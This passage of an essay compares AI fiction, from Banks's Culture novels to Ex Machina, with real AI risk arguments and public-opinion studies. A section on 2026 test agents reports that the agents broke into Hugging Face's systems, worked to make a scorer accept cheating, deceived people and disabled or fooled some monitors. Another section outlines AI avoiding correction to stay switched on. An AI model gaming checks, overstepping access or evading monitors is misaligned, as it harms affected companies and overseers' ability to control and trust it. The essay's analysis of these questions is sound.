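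Individuals can leave too, and join a civilisation that suits them better. They lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, keeps them from arriving with too great an advantage over the locals. Someone who wants to be worshipped on a backward planet may fly there in his own ship, but Contact can follow and stop him.

The Culture has no written laws and no prisons. Rude people stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the games expert Jernau Gurgeh explains this to an official of the Empire of Azad, which keeps order with torture and executions. The official can't believe this is the whole punishment, but Gurgeh thinks the social consequences are bad enough, since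 nobody wants to talk to such a person at a party.

In the Culture novels, the drone that guards a murderer for life is a severe restriction, but it leaves his mind unaltered and interferes only with violence. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" watch everybody, including people who have never hurt anyone, and prevent far more than murder.

| | Under the humanoids | In the Culture |
|---|---|---|
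| What the machines aim at | Serving people and guarding them from harm | Living, experiencing and understanding, with people's welfare as one of their interests |
| Risky pastimes | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Rebels and violent people | Brain surgery | Exile by choice for rebels; treatment and a slap-drone for murderers |
| Leaving | The humanoids follow people to other planets | Allowed, under Contact's supervision |
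| Who decides for the machines | One brain | Many Minds, which sometimes disagree |

The most surprising difference is in the machines' aims. The humanoids exist to serve people, while the Culture's AIs have no order to protect anybody. Their designers, nearly always other AIs, make them want to live, experience things and enjoy their own thoughts. Banks argues only that such machines might well agree to help the civilisation that produced them. The Minds are therefore free to value a person's choices as well as her safety, but no rule obliges them to keep doing so.

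### Safeguards or good will

The Culture's human citizens could not enforce any of their freedoms, and could do nothing if the Minds abolished voting or stopped people from leaving. A Hub or another machine normally carries out the result of a referendum, with people serving as liaison officers. On a starship, people can't vote on much, and Banks jokes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to their guests. Anyone who wants to leave needs a ship, and nearly all the ships have Minds.

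The number of Minds is a better reason for confidence. The Peace faction shows that they don't all think alike, so a Mind that turned tyrant would probably have to face the others. The humanoids have only one brain, and nothing in their world can oppose it. The Minds' check on each other is real, but it depends on the other Minds caring about the people concerned, and it fails if all the Minds change together.

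Banks also argues that no central power can hold a civilisation of space habitats together by force. A state can besiege a rebellious town, but a space habitat is nearly self-sufficient and hard to attack without destroying it. This protects an Orbital from a distant government or company trying to control it, but does little for the people living there if their own Hub turns against them, because the Hub runs the systems that keep them alive.

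The Culture's freedoms also help well-meaning Minds notice their mistakes, though they would not restrain Minds that had stopped meaning well. Banks reasons that because changing sex is easy, people will drift towards whichever sex has the better life, and the rest of society will notice that something is unfair. Similarly, if most people spend their days drugged, something must be wrong with reality. The Minds can learn from such choices, from votes and from departures, because nobody gets into trouble for them. Underhill has to claim that he is happy, so the humanoids learn nothing from him.

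Banks simply makes the Minds benevolent, as Yoshiura and Wells make their robots decent, so his novels don't help anyone build a benevolent machine.

### The pets objection

The most common criticism is that people in the Culture are pets. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* emphasises that the Minds govern the worlds people live in, and finds "dark places" in this liberal utopia. Banks himself included the criticism in his first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*. Its hero, Horza, fights for the Idirans although he doesn't share their religion, because he thinks they are at least on the side of life, whereas the Culture has handed itself over to machines.

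Horza's mission is to capture a Mind hiding in the tunnels of a dead planet. The Idiran soldiers he meets there turn on him and his companions, and he dies of his injuries after Balveda, the Culture agent he has taken prisoner, tries to save him. The Mind survives and later takes his name. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) reads the book as the gradual undermining of Horza's prejudice, until he realises that he has been on the wrong side. The plot makes his allies look worse than his enemies, but the Idirans' cruelty doesn't show that he was wrong to object to who is in charge of the Culture.

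Banks hardly denies the complaint. In his essay he writes that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He says the same of drones, which are machines, so the description concerns ability rather than species. He partly answers the complaint by arguing that people hate feeling useless as much as feeling exploited, so a good society has to leave them something to contribute. Factories, for example, can be given more supervision when more people want to do that work.

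A defender could add that people in the Culture, unlike pets, can vote, found breakaway societies and decide when to die. This is a fair answer to the charge that they live like pets, but it doesn't resolve the question of power, because the Minds could later take these freedoms away. The Culture could therefore be acceptable to someone who cares only about quality of life, but not to someone who thinks people should be able to dismiss their rulers.

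Jude Roberts, who interviewed Banks by email in 2010 for a doctorate on the Culture, writes that Banks used these books as "a political platform and an ethical playground". That seems a fair description of how they treat the pets objection, because Banks wanted readers to like the Culture but also gave its enemies persuasive things to say.

### Contact and its dirty tricks

According to Banks, people in the Culture would find life slightly empty if they only enjoyed themselves, and Contact's good works among less fortunate civilisations let them feel useful at second hand. Those good works draw the other main criticism of the Culture, that it meddles in societies that haven't asked for help. Bella Caledonia calls Special Circumstances, the part of Contact that handles the most delicate jobs, the "dirty tricks section".

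*The Player of Games* shows the tricks from the victim's side. Gurgeh is famous, comfortable and bored. A drone named Mawhrin-Skel, which claims that Special Circumstances threw it out, helps him cheat in a game and then blackmails him with a recording, which pushes him into a mission for Contact. He travels to Azad, where a vast and complicated game determines who holds each office, including that of emperor. Gurgeh beats one opponent after another, and in the last match he is about to defeat the emperor, who responds with a massacre. The emperor dies and the empire falls apart. The ending reveals that the drone had been working for the Culture all along and had accompanied Gurgeh to Azad in disguise.

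The best defence of the Culture's interference is the empire of Azad. Its rulers watch torture as entertainment, and a drone takes Gurgeh through the poor parts of the capital to show him how other people live. Leaving such an empire alone would have meant abandoning its victims. Banks writes in his essay that Contact prefers to help other civilisations develop their own potential rather than turn them into small copies of the Culture. He carefully says that the Culture "would claim" its policy is benign.

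The defence justifies intervening in Azad, but it doesn't excuse the blackmail. Gurgeh might have agreed if somebody had told him the truth. The Culture respects its citizens' choices when they want to climb mountains, but when a Mind's plan needed Gurgeh in particular, Special Circumstances arranged his choice for him. No one asked the people of Azad either, and they had to live through the collapse.

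*Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) raises a broader worry, that the Culture spreads because it is so easy to join, whether or not its way of life is the best one. Heath builds on a comparison a friend used to introduce him to the books. The friend likened the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand, because any breed released there turns into the same kind of dog within a couple of generations. On this view, Contact's good works are how the Culture reproduces, however sincere its agents are. This is hard to disprove, because a benevolent civilisation and a merely contagious one would both win people over. But a way of life can also spread because people who know the alternatives prefer it, and the Culture lets its members leave.

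### AI company leaders on the Culture

Some people who run AI companies have named the Culture as a future they like. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, discusses *The Player of Games* near the end of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), which describes how good the world could become with powerful AI. He writes that the Culture rests on principles much like the ones he argues for. He takes Gurgeh's victory to mean that fairness, cooperation and autonomy can win even in a game designed by a ruthless society.

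The novel partly supports Amodei, since Gurgeh plays best against the emperor when his style comes to resemble the Culture. But Gurgeh was blackmailed into going, and the Culture could have crushed Azad by force, so his victory is weak evidence that good values win by themselves. Amodei's passage discusses the Culture's values but leaves out the Minds, although Banks's people can live by those values largely because machines run everything else.

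Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has gone further in identifying himself with Banks. In a 2018 post he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and his rocket company, SpaceX, named two of its landing platforms after ships in *The Player of Games*, "Just Read the Instructions" and "Of Course I Still Love You". The label is about half right, because Banks summed up the politics of life in space as "socialism within, anarchy without" and wrote in the same essay that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than the market. The Culture has no companies, so nobody there owns a Mind.

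## What the stories have in common and how they compare with real AI systems

In all seven cases, the machine is confined or tied to people, and one side depends on the other. Most of these arrangements eventually break down.

| Works | What holds the machine | Who depends on whom | What breaks the arrangement | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus*; *2001* | Nothing holds Colossus; the crew can disconnect HAL | The country relies on Colossus for defence, and the crew on HAL for air | The leaders cut a data link; the astronauts plan to disconnect HAL | Colossus rules the world; Bowman shuts HAL down |
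| *Neuromancer*; *Ghost in the Shell* | Law, police and the owner's security | Each AI needs a person for its merger | A burglary; an escape from a government department | Both AIs merge with another mind, out of the law's reach |
| *Ex Machina* | A locked room | Ava needs Caleb to change the locks | Caleb's sympathy | Nathan is dead, Caleb is trapped and Ava is free |
| *Beatless* | Isolation from networks; a legal owner for Lacia | Society needs robot labour, and Lacia needs Arato's consent | Machines that Higgins designed escape | Higgins accepts a shutdown, and Lacia returns to Arato |
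| Asimov's stories; *Time of Eve*; *Murderbot* | Laws or a device inside the mind | People rely on robots for work, planning and protection | People weaken a law, or a machine reinterprets or disables its controls | Nestor 10 is destroyed, the Machines keep their power, Tex falls silent again and Murderbot goes free |
| *Her*; *Klara and the Sun*; *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | Purchase and attachment | Owners want company; Klara and the digients need somebody to keep them | One side outgrows the other, or the money runs out | Samantha leaves, Klara ends up in a scrapyard and Derek sells a copy of Marco |
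| "With Folded Hands"; the Culture novels | Almost nothing | People rely on the machines for everything | Nothing; Sledge's attempt fails | The machines stay in charge |

Machines in these stories usually need a human's help to get past a barrier. Caleb reprograms the locks, 3Jane says the password, and Arato accepts a contract in the street. The exceptions are Murderbot, which hacks its own governor module, and the operating systems in *Her*, which write the update that frees them from their hardware.

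The endings depend more on who still needs whom than on how strong the barrier was. Samantha no longer needs Theodore by the time she leaves, and Ava no longer needs Caleb once she is out. Klara can't support herself, so the family decides what becomes of her. Colossus fits this pattern less well because it still needs technicians when it takes over, though it can threaten them. Murderbot doesn't fit at all, since it could stay away from Dr. Mensah but comes back.

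In three of the stories, people regain control of a dangerous machine. Bowman disconnects HAL, a physicist destroys Nestor 10 with gamma rays, and Higgins agrees to shut down. People can reach all three machines. Colossus is also in one place, but nobody can get in, and the merged mind in *Neuromancer* is spread across the whole network.

The Culture comes closest to a lasting coexistence that people enjoy, and Banks has to find his plots outside it, among its enemies and in the empire of Azad.

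### Japanese companions and Western rebels

Many commentators say that Western stories portray robots as threatening while Japanese stories portray them as friendly. The full title of Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) contrasts "Western Revolutionaries" with "Japanese Companions". CS-SIS's *Techno Animism versus Replacement Theory* (2023), a post on an American law librarians' blog, traces the West's evil robots to *R.U.R.* and describes Japanese robots as friends of children or forces for good. The usual explanation is that Shinto allows objects to have spirits, whereas Christianity separates things with souls from things without them.

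The Japanese works discussed here don't fit the claim very well. The Puppet Master gives a man false memories of a wife and daughter, Snowdrop's petals turn machines against people, and Brau 1589 in *Pluto* has killed someone. *Time of Eve* is gentler but still shows a Japan full of anti-robot advertising. But several machines in the English-language works are kind or at least well-meaning, including Klara, Tex's American cousins in Asimov and the drone that fusses over Fal 'Ngeestra.

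The endings give the claim more support. *Ghost in the Shell*, *Beatless* and *Time of Eve* bring a person and a machine closer together, while *Colossus*, *Ex Machina* and "With Folded Hands" leave a man at a machine's mercy. But three Japanese works, chosen for variety, can't represent a national tradition. Murderbot's return to Mensah is also as warm as anything in those three.

Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) make a more careful claim in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*. They write that good also fights evil in Japanese manga, but that both robots and humans can be on either side. This fits *Beatless* and *Pluto* well, but it also fits the sequels to *The Terminator*, where one robot protects people from another.

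They mainly studied what people think of robots. They gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire about negative attitudes, with 14 statements such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and worried about robots' possible effects on society and about the emotional side of dealing with them. The sample was not representative of any country. About half the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and only 21 were Mexican.

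MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho compared university staff in Japan and the United States, using both direct questions and tests of automatic associations. Both groups associated pleasant things more with people than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with people. The researchers concluded that history, economic structure and government policy probably explain Japan's use of robots better than attitudes do. A diploma thesis by Kanya (2024), *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, also failed to confirm Japan's reputation, since its Japanese participants felt more uneasy about the robot they saw than the Austrians did.

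*Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) did find a narrower difference. In the first experiment, Americans were more comfortable than Japanese participants with two simple home robots. In the second, 200 Americans and 193 Japanese each saw one of four pictures and rated how comfortable they would feel. Two groups saw the same photograph of a woman, but the researchers told one group she was a robot.

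| Picture | Average comfort among Americans (0–10) | Average comfort among Japanese (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| A woman, labelled as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri, a simple home robot | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine, a robot built to look like her | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Calling the woman in the photograph a robot lowered her score by 3.7 points among American participants and 1.7 among Japanese participants. The Japanese participants also rated robots as slightly more lifelike than the Americans did, which may partly explain the smaller drop. The participants came from crowdsourcing websites, so they may not be typical of either country.

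These studies therefore support at most a weaker version of the popular claim. Japanese people don't seem to like robots more in general, but they may mind less when a robot resembles a person. None of the studies tested whether stories are the cause. Amanda Rees, a historian of science, suggests the supposed divide may have less to do with machines than with what people from different cultures assume about one another.

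### Stories as evidence

Almost every attempt in the table to confine a machine fails, at least in part. But confinement that holds makes a poor plot, so these failures don't show how often real confinement fails. Arato's trust in Lacia works out only because Hase decided that it would, so it isn't evidence that trusting a real AI would work out either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake generalizing from fictional evidence. He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* starts with his experience that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

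Yudkowsky says people treat these films as if they were historical cases, though he admits that hardly anyone believes they are prophecies. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But if someone suggests building a very intelligent machine, people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it were a real war in a distant country. He caught himself doing the same when somebody used a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He objected that this character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character didn't exist.

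He gives two reasons why even a careful author's story is a bad forecast. First, some likely futures are dull. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. Second, a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, each of which makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true.

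Yudkowsky uses information theory to explain what goes wrong when a discussion begins with a film. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If, for illustration, the future in *The Matrix* is one of 2 to the power of 100 equally likely futures, narrowing these to four takes 98 bits, and picking it out of the four takes only two more. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few possibilities worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step, even if he answers no.

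The essay is convincing about forecasts, but readers can still learn from stories, because they can check some of the claims for themselves. The loophole that Calvin finds in the weakened First Law of "Little Lost Robot" is in the wording of the rule, so it doesn't depend on the story. Her belief that robots resent their inferiors, however, is true in the story only if Asimov says so. Similarly, *Colossus* can show that a wall that keeps out saboteurs also keeps out the designer, but it can't show that a missile computer would want to rule the world.

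### What drives the machines

Many of these plots depend on a machine having feelings. Caleb helps Ava because he believes she is conscious, and the Puppet Master asks for asylum as a living being. Nestor 10 attacks Calvin out of wounded pride. A reader who knows AI risk mainly from such stories could reasonably conclude that AI poses no risk until machines become conscious or start to hate us.

The argument that worries researchers needs none of this. It runs roughly as follows.

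1. Developers train an AI system to do well by some measure, and the measure may differ from what they really want.
2. A capable system can find ways of doing well that nobody foresaw, including harmful ones.
3. Because of instrumental convergence, such a system may try to stay switched on, gain resources and avoid correction, whatever its goal is.
4. If the system is more capable than the people overseeing it, they may not be able to stop it.

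Each step can be disputed. A measure may be so close to what the developers want that the difference does little harm, and a system that is good at its task may still make no long-term plans. But pointing out that the machine has no feelings doesn't refute any of the steps. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that early articles about the institute's work always had a Terminator in them, although real systems "have no malevolence". She was correcting the films, and a lack of malevolence is no reason to think the systems are safe.

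The stories closest to the argument are fairly old, and their machines don't need to hate anybody. The humanoids follow their Prime Directive, the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" protect humanity, and Colossus prevents war. HAL belongs with them if one accepts Clarke's explanation that it was given conflicting orders.

Even these stories get something important wrong, because in them somebody writes the goal down in words and the machine takes the words too literally or too broadly. Today's systems learn through training, which Walton (2024) explains for readers of fiction in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*. A model often starts with random numbers, called weights, on the connections between its parts. A training program measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. People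 choose the data and the measure of error, but they don't write the rules that the model ends up with.

Asimov's engineers know the wording of the First Law, even when they misjudge its effects, but developers can't look up a trained model's goal. They have to infer it from the model's behavior or its weights, which are hard to interpret. Wording the goal better would therefore solve less of the problem for a trained model than for the humanoids.

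### The test agents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

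OpenAI first reported that its agents' goal was to steal the benchmark's answers. METR then investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and reached a slightly different conclusion in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the program that scored their results worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they worked together for days on getting that program to accept cheating.

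OpenAI's agents got out and broke into a real company in order to do better on a test. As far as anyone can tell, they weren't seeking freedom or revenge. No machine in the seven cases has a similar motive. The nearest comparison is Ava, who is also taking a test, but she uses it to escape.

The finding is limited because METR spent six days at OpenAI and the agents' own records aren't fully reliable: noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. "Motive" here means whatever best explains a pattern of actions, with no claim that the agents felt anything. METR also puts the word in quotation marks when it asks what motive drove such incidents and how training produced it.

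The incidents support the first two steps of the argument better than the third. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or seem to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking extreme steps to gain lasting power. Colossus takes power within days, so the film is a poor guide to what these agents have done so far. More capable systems may behave differently from these agents.

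METR found that the most advanced models did their reasoning on hard tasks in ordinary language, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. It also found that real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool some of them. Monitoring that works most of the time is harder to dramatise and to judge than the failures in the stories, where a guard usually fails once and completely, like Nathan asleep with the key card in his pocket.

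### What films and television leave out

In *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel, who runs the Sci-fi Interfaces site, tried to measure the gap between AI stories and experts' concerns. Eight people at a workshop listed every AI they could remember from films and television, and Noessel later added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb. The final list had more than a hundred entries, from *Metropolis* (1927) to productions of 2017.

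For each one, he wrote down the takeaways, meaning what an audience might reasonably conclude about real AI, such as "AI will seek to subjugate us". He then read manifestos on AI, including the principles from the 2017 Asilomar conference of AI researchers, and reduced them to a list of recommended actions, which he called imperatives. Finally, he matched the takeaways with the imperatives and looked at which items on each list had no match.

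In *Untold AI video*, Noessel sorts the imperatives into five groups. In June 2018, 22 imperatives had a match on screen and 27 had none. The number without a match rose to 29 when he added Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped write.

| What the manifestos want | Examples that appear on screen | Examples that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The right kind of AI | Goals that match ours; a way to correct or unplug the machine | Decisions that people can understand and appeal against |
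| Good methods for building it | AI that borrows safeguards from other fields | More funding, cooperation and a wider range of people involved |
| Control of the risks | A ban on autonomous weapons; privacy laws | Help for workers who lose jobs; liability law |
| Monitoring | A watch for malicious AI | Measurements that show when an AI is becoming dangerous |
| An accurate public picture of AI | None | Better understanding of AI, especially among legislators |

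He also found 12 takeaways in the stories that appeared in no manifesto. In some, AI is evil from the start, wants to become human, or learns to value life because people are lovable. The idea that a machine might suddenly develop feelings by accident was the tenth most common takeaway in the whole survey. About 74 percent of the AIs were robots, although software with no body can do as much harm.

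Noessel has a simple explanation for some of the gaps. Building something takes a long time and looks repetitive, so films reduce it to a montage. A monitor is awkward to portray because the audience has to understand both the AI and the thing watching it. In his notes on monitoring, though, he says he has no idea why screen fiction neglects it. He suggests that police and courtroom dramas, with their proven formulas, could easily introduce AIs and their problems.

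He also ranked the shows. Each earned one point for every takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for every myth, and he multiplied the total by the show's score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The television series *Person of Interest* came first, *Alien* second, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* third, *2001* fourth and *Ex Machina* sixth. The order shouldn't be taken too seriously, because multiplying by review scores means a well-reviewed film with average ideas could beat a poorly reviewed one with excellent ideas.

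Noessel acknowledges the study's weaknesses. He did the matching himself, and another reader might have matched the lists differently. Long franchises such as *The Terminator* count several times, and he had to sum up whole television series in a line. The ranking is also meant to reward films that stick to "the science", but the manifestos are mostly opinions about what people should do, so a film that disagreed with all of them might still turn out to be right.

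Some of the gaps apply more to screen fiction than to fiction as a whole. In "The Evitable Conflict", a Machine refuses to explain its figures and an engineer can't appeal against them. Liability is central to *Beatless*, whose anime version came out too late for the survey, and the characters in Čapek's 1920 play argue about mass unemployment. Prose can spend several pages on a contract or a disputed calculation, which is harder to do in a film.

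### Metaphor and distraction

In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an essay for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, the political scientist Isabella Hermann argues that robots in films express old human fears and wishes and stand for people whom society treats as outsiders. To do this, a fictional AI has to be almighty or magical, while a real one is a tool for translating texts or sorting job applications. Hermann thinks people who check such films for accuracy misunderstand what they are about.

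In *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, Hermann (2020) reads *Ex Machina* as a film about a male-dominated technology industry that feels threatened by intelligent women, represented by Ava. She sees the robot workers in the film *I, Robot* as effectively slaves, who raise questions about exploitation, colonialism and race. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) adds that Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, stands for any oppressive system that nobody can argue with. Her best example is the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, which replaced Aldous Huxley's human world government with an AI.

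Reading the AI as a metaphor works for many of the stories. Čapek said that he cared more about men than about robots, and Nathan's cupboards in *Ex Machina* are hard to understand as a point about computer security. But a story can be a metaphor and also be about actual machines. Garland also talked about *Ex Machina* as a film about machines that might one day be conscious and have rights. The metaphor doesn't fit *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* very well, because much of the trouble comes from features that only software has, such as an outdated platform and the ability to be copied.

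Hermann also claims that the stories distract from harm that AI is already doing. Her main example is predictive policing in the United States, where a program learns from old police records and sends officers back to the same groups, mostly Black Americans. No machine rebels, so people who expect the Terminator may not notice anything wrong. In 2024 she also asked whether warnings about human extinction draw attention away from privacy, copyright and working conditions, and noted that some of those giving the warnings are building the technology.

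Walton goes further and suggests that science fiction may be an especially bad place to think about AI. Walton looked mainly at short stories from the previous ten years and found that most still deal with twentieth-century questions, such as whether a machine can love. Harms like energy use, surveillance and growing inequality have no good equivalent in a story about an aggrieved robot. In Walton's view, even *Klara and the Sun*, which raises the difficulty of explaining what an AI does, misrepresents that difficulty. Klara tells us her thoughts throughout the book, so she is hard to know only in the way a person is, whereas a real model is hard to interpret because its workings are spread over a vast number of weights.

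The usual reply is that people can care about both present and future harms. Many of the documents in Noessel's survey cover both. Their recommendations include fair criminal justice, protection for workers, unbiased systems, and control over machines far more capable than today's. In some cases the two kinds of harm have the same cause, which is that a system does well by the wrong measure. A policing program that reproduces old arrest patterns is one example, because it does well by the measure its makers chose.

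This reply shows that the concerns are compatible, but they can still compete for legislators' time and newspaper space. A picture of the Terminator, for example, takes up room that might have gone to a picture of a police database. Neither Hermann nor Walton measured whether stories affect audiences this way. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on either side of the divide. It harmed a real company in the present, as Hermann's examples do, but it happened because agents overstepped their limits and their makers didn't stop them in time, which is the kind of event she had assigned to science fiction.

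## What the stories do to public opinion and to governments

Hermann and Walton worry about how AI stories affect readers and viewers. Other researchers have tried to measure this effect by interviewing and surveying people and by showing them films or texts. They find that stories supply much of the language people use to talk about AI but have less influence on what people believe. Many of the studies were done before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they describe a public that knew AI mainly from films, the news and voice assistants.

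### Bad futures come easily

Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for *Envisioning AI futures*. They interviewed half of the students in 2021 and 2022 and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was taking a science or engineering degree or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected.

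Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction unprompted. For many, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. About a third named a well-known work and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. When asked for a distant negative future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in a simulated world and draw energy from their bodies.

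Films can influence people who haven't seen them. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never watched it. Another knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it during the interview.

The students had more trouble describing a good future. Many said little beyond hoping for better healthcare and education, or for robots that cook and wash the dishes. The only hopeful examples they mentioned from science fiction were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Ease, the hope that Cave and Dihal pair with the fear of obsolescence, was by far the most common theme. The good futures differed from the present mainly in having better appliances, whereas the bad ones overturned whole societies through civil war or machine dictatorship.

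Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". People can picture and describe bad futures with AI more easily than good ones, because their culture supplies ready-made plots for the bad ones. Vicsek and Pinter think this matters politically, since people who can't describe a good future will find it hard to argue for one. They suggest a remedy called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

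The interviews clearly show the difference but not its cause. Even without films, people may agree about what a catastrophe looks like and disagree about what makes a good society. Testing this would mean giving people detailed hopeful stories and seeing whether their own descriptions improved. The claim about political consequences is also an argument rather than a finding. The sample consists of young, educated people in one capital city, so it can't show how common the gap is elsewhere, although the students talked almost entirely about Hollywood films known worldwide.

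### What the students believed

The students could describe a robot uprising, but only two of them considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it, partly because films need conflict to sell tickets. Those who thought the extreme scenarios could happen at all usually placed them 100 to 200 years in the future.

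The later group relied less on films. Many of them had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought a chatbot's fluency made the films look less far-fetched, while others thought it showed how much the films exaggerate. The two groups were different people, interviewed about three years apart, so other things may have contributed to the change. But several students said their views had shifted as they got to know real systems.

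### Two American surveys from 2020

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 people in the United States, conducted in spring 2020 with quotas for age, education and gender. Respondents named entertainment as a source of information about AI almost as often as the news (560 and 572 respondents, respectively). Yet their beliefs were fairly sober. About half thought AI could replace human jobs, and fewer than one in five thought it could take over the world. Optimists about the future of AI outnumbered pessimists, 49 percent to 20 percent.

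Nader and colleagues found that respondents who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in an AI takeover. They did find differences between people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in their paper and exclude undecided respondents.

| Belief | Among those who find the portrayals realistic | Among those who don't | Odds ratio |
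|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |

The first group was a little under three times as likely as the second to imagine a relationship with an AI. The paper describes it as nearly four times more likely, but that figure is the odds ratio, which compares the number of people who hold a belief with the number who don't (153 to 208 in the first group and 23 to 126 in the second). The gap on world takeover is only five points and, on these counts alone, could easily be due to chance. The abstract gives the significance threshold as p < 0.5, evidently a misprint, since the methods section gives 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, results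 that chance produces half the time would count as significant.

None of these links shows that films caused the beliefs. Somebody who already thinks she could love a machine will probably find *Her* realistic, so the belief may come first. A third factor may also shape both the belief and the opinion of the film. For example, men and younger, more educated and urban respondents were more open to a relationship with an AI, and they may also judge films differently. People also don't always remember where they picked up an idea, as the seven students in Budapest showed.

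Asking the same people twice helps with some of this, because researchers can see whose opinions change. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They began by asking for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as robots or computers. Eleven percent named science fiction, including 35 people who mentioned *The Terminator* or its defence network Skynet and ten who mentioned HAL or *2001*.

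Brewer and colleagues then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. How much science fiction people watched predicted neither their support in March nor any change by the autumn. But support rose by about a third of a point more among people who followed technology news almost every day than among people who seldom did. This may be because most news coverage at the time presented AI as progress.

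Science fiction was linked to opinions of AI only in combination with other habits, and the direction of the link depended on the habit. Among regular viewers of science fiction, those who often talked about technology with friends or family were less favourable to AI than those who never did, with predicted scores of 1.77 and 2.65. But among people who regularly followed technology news, regular viewers were more favourable than people who never watched science fiction, at 2.89 against 2.30. Brewer and colleagues suggest that people mostly talk about the menacing machines, while the news makes those machines seem exaggerated. Together, the combinations explained less than one percent of the differences in opinion, so they don't support strong conclusions.

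### What experiments add

An experiment can test cause more directly, because participants are randomly assigned to what they see. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran one on the debate over autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons killer robots, and their opponents accuse them of frightening the public with science fiction. Young and Carpenter summarise their 2018 experiment in an article for Good Authority, a political science site.

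In one survey, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans said which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of the films when they answered questions about the weapons. For the sample as a whole, neither the reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference to those answers.

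Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that reminding the most devoted fans of such films strengthened their opposition. The reminder is better evidence of cause than the viewing, because the researchers assigned it at random, whereas the fans chose which films to watch. But the result covers only a small group, and it concerns the effect of being reminded of films rather than of seeing them. The article describes the effect among fans as strong but gives no figure.

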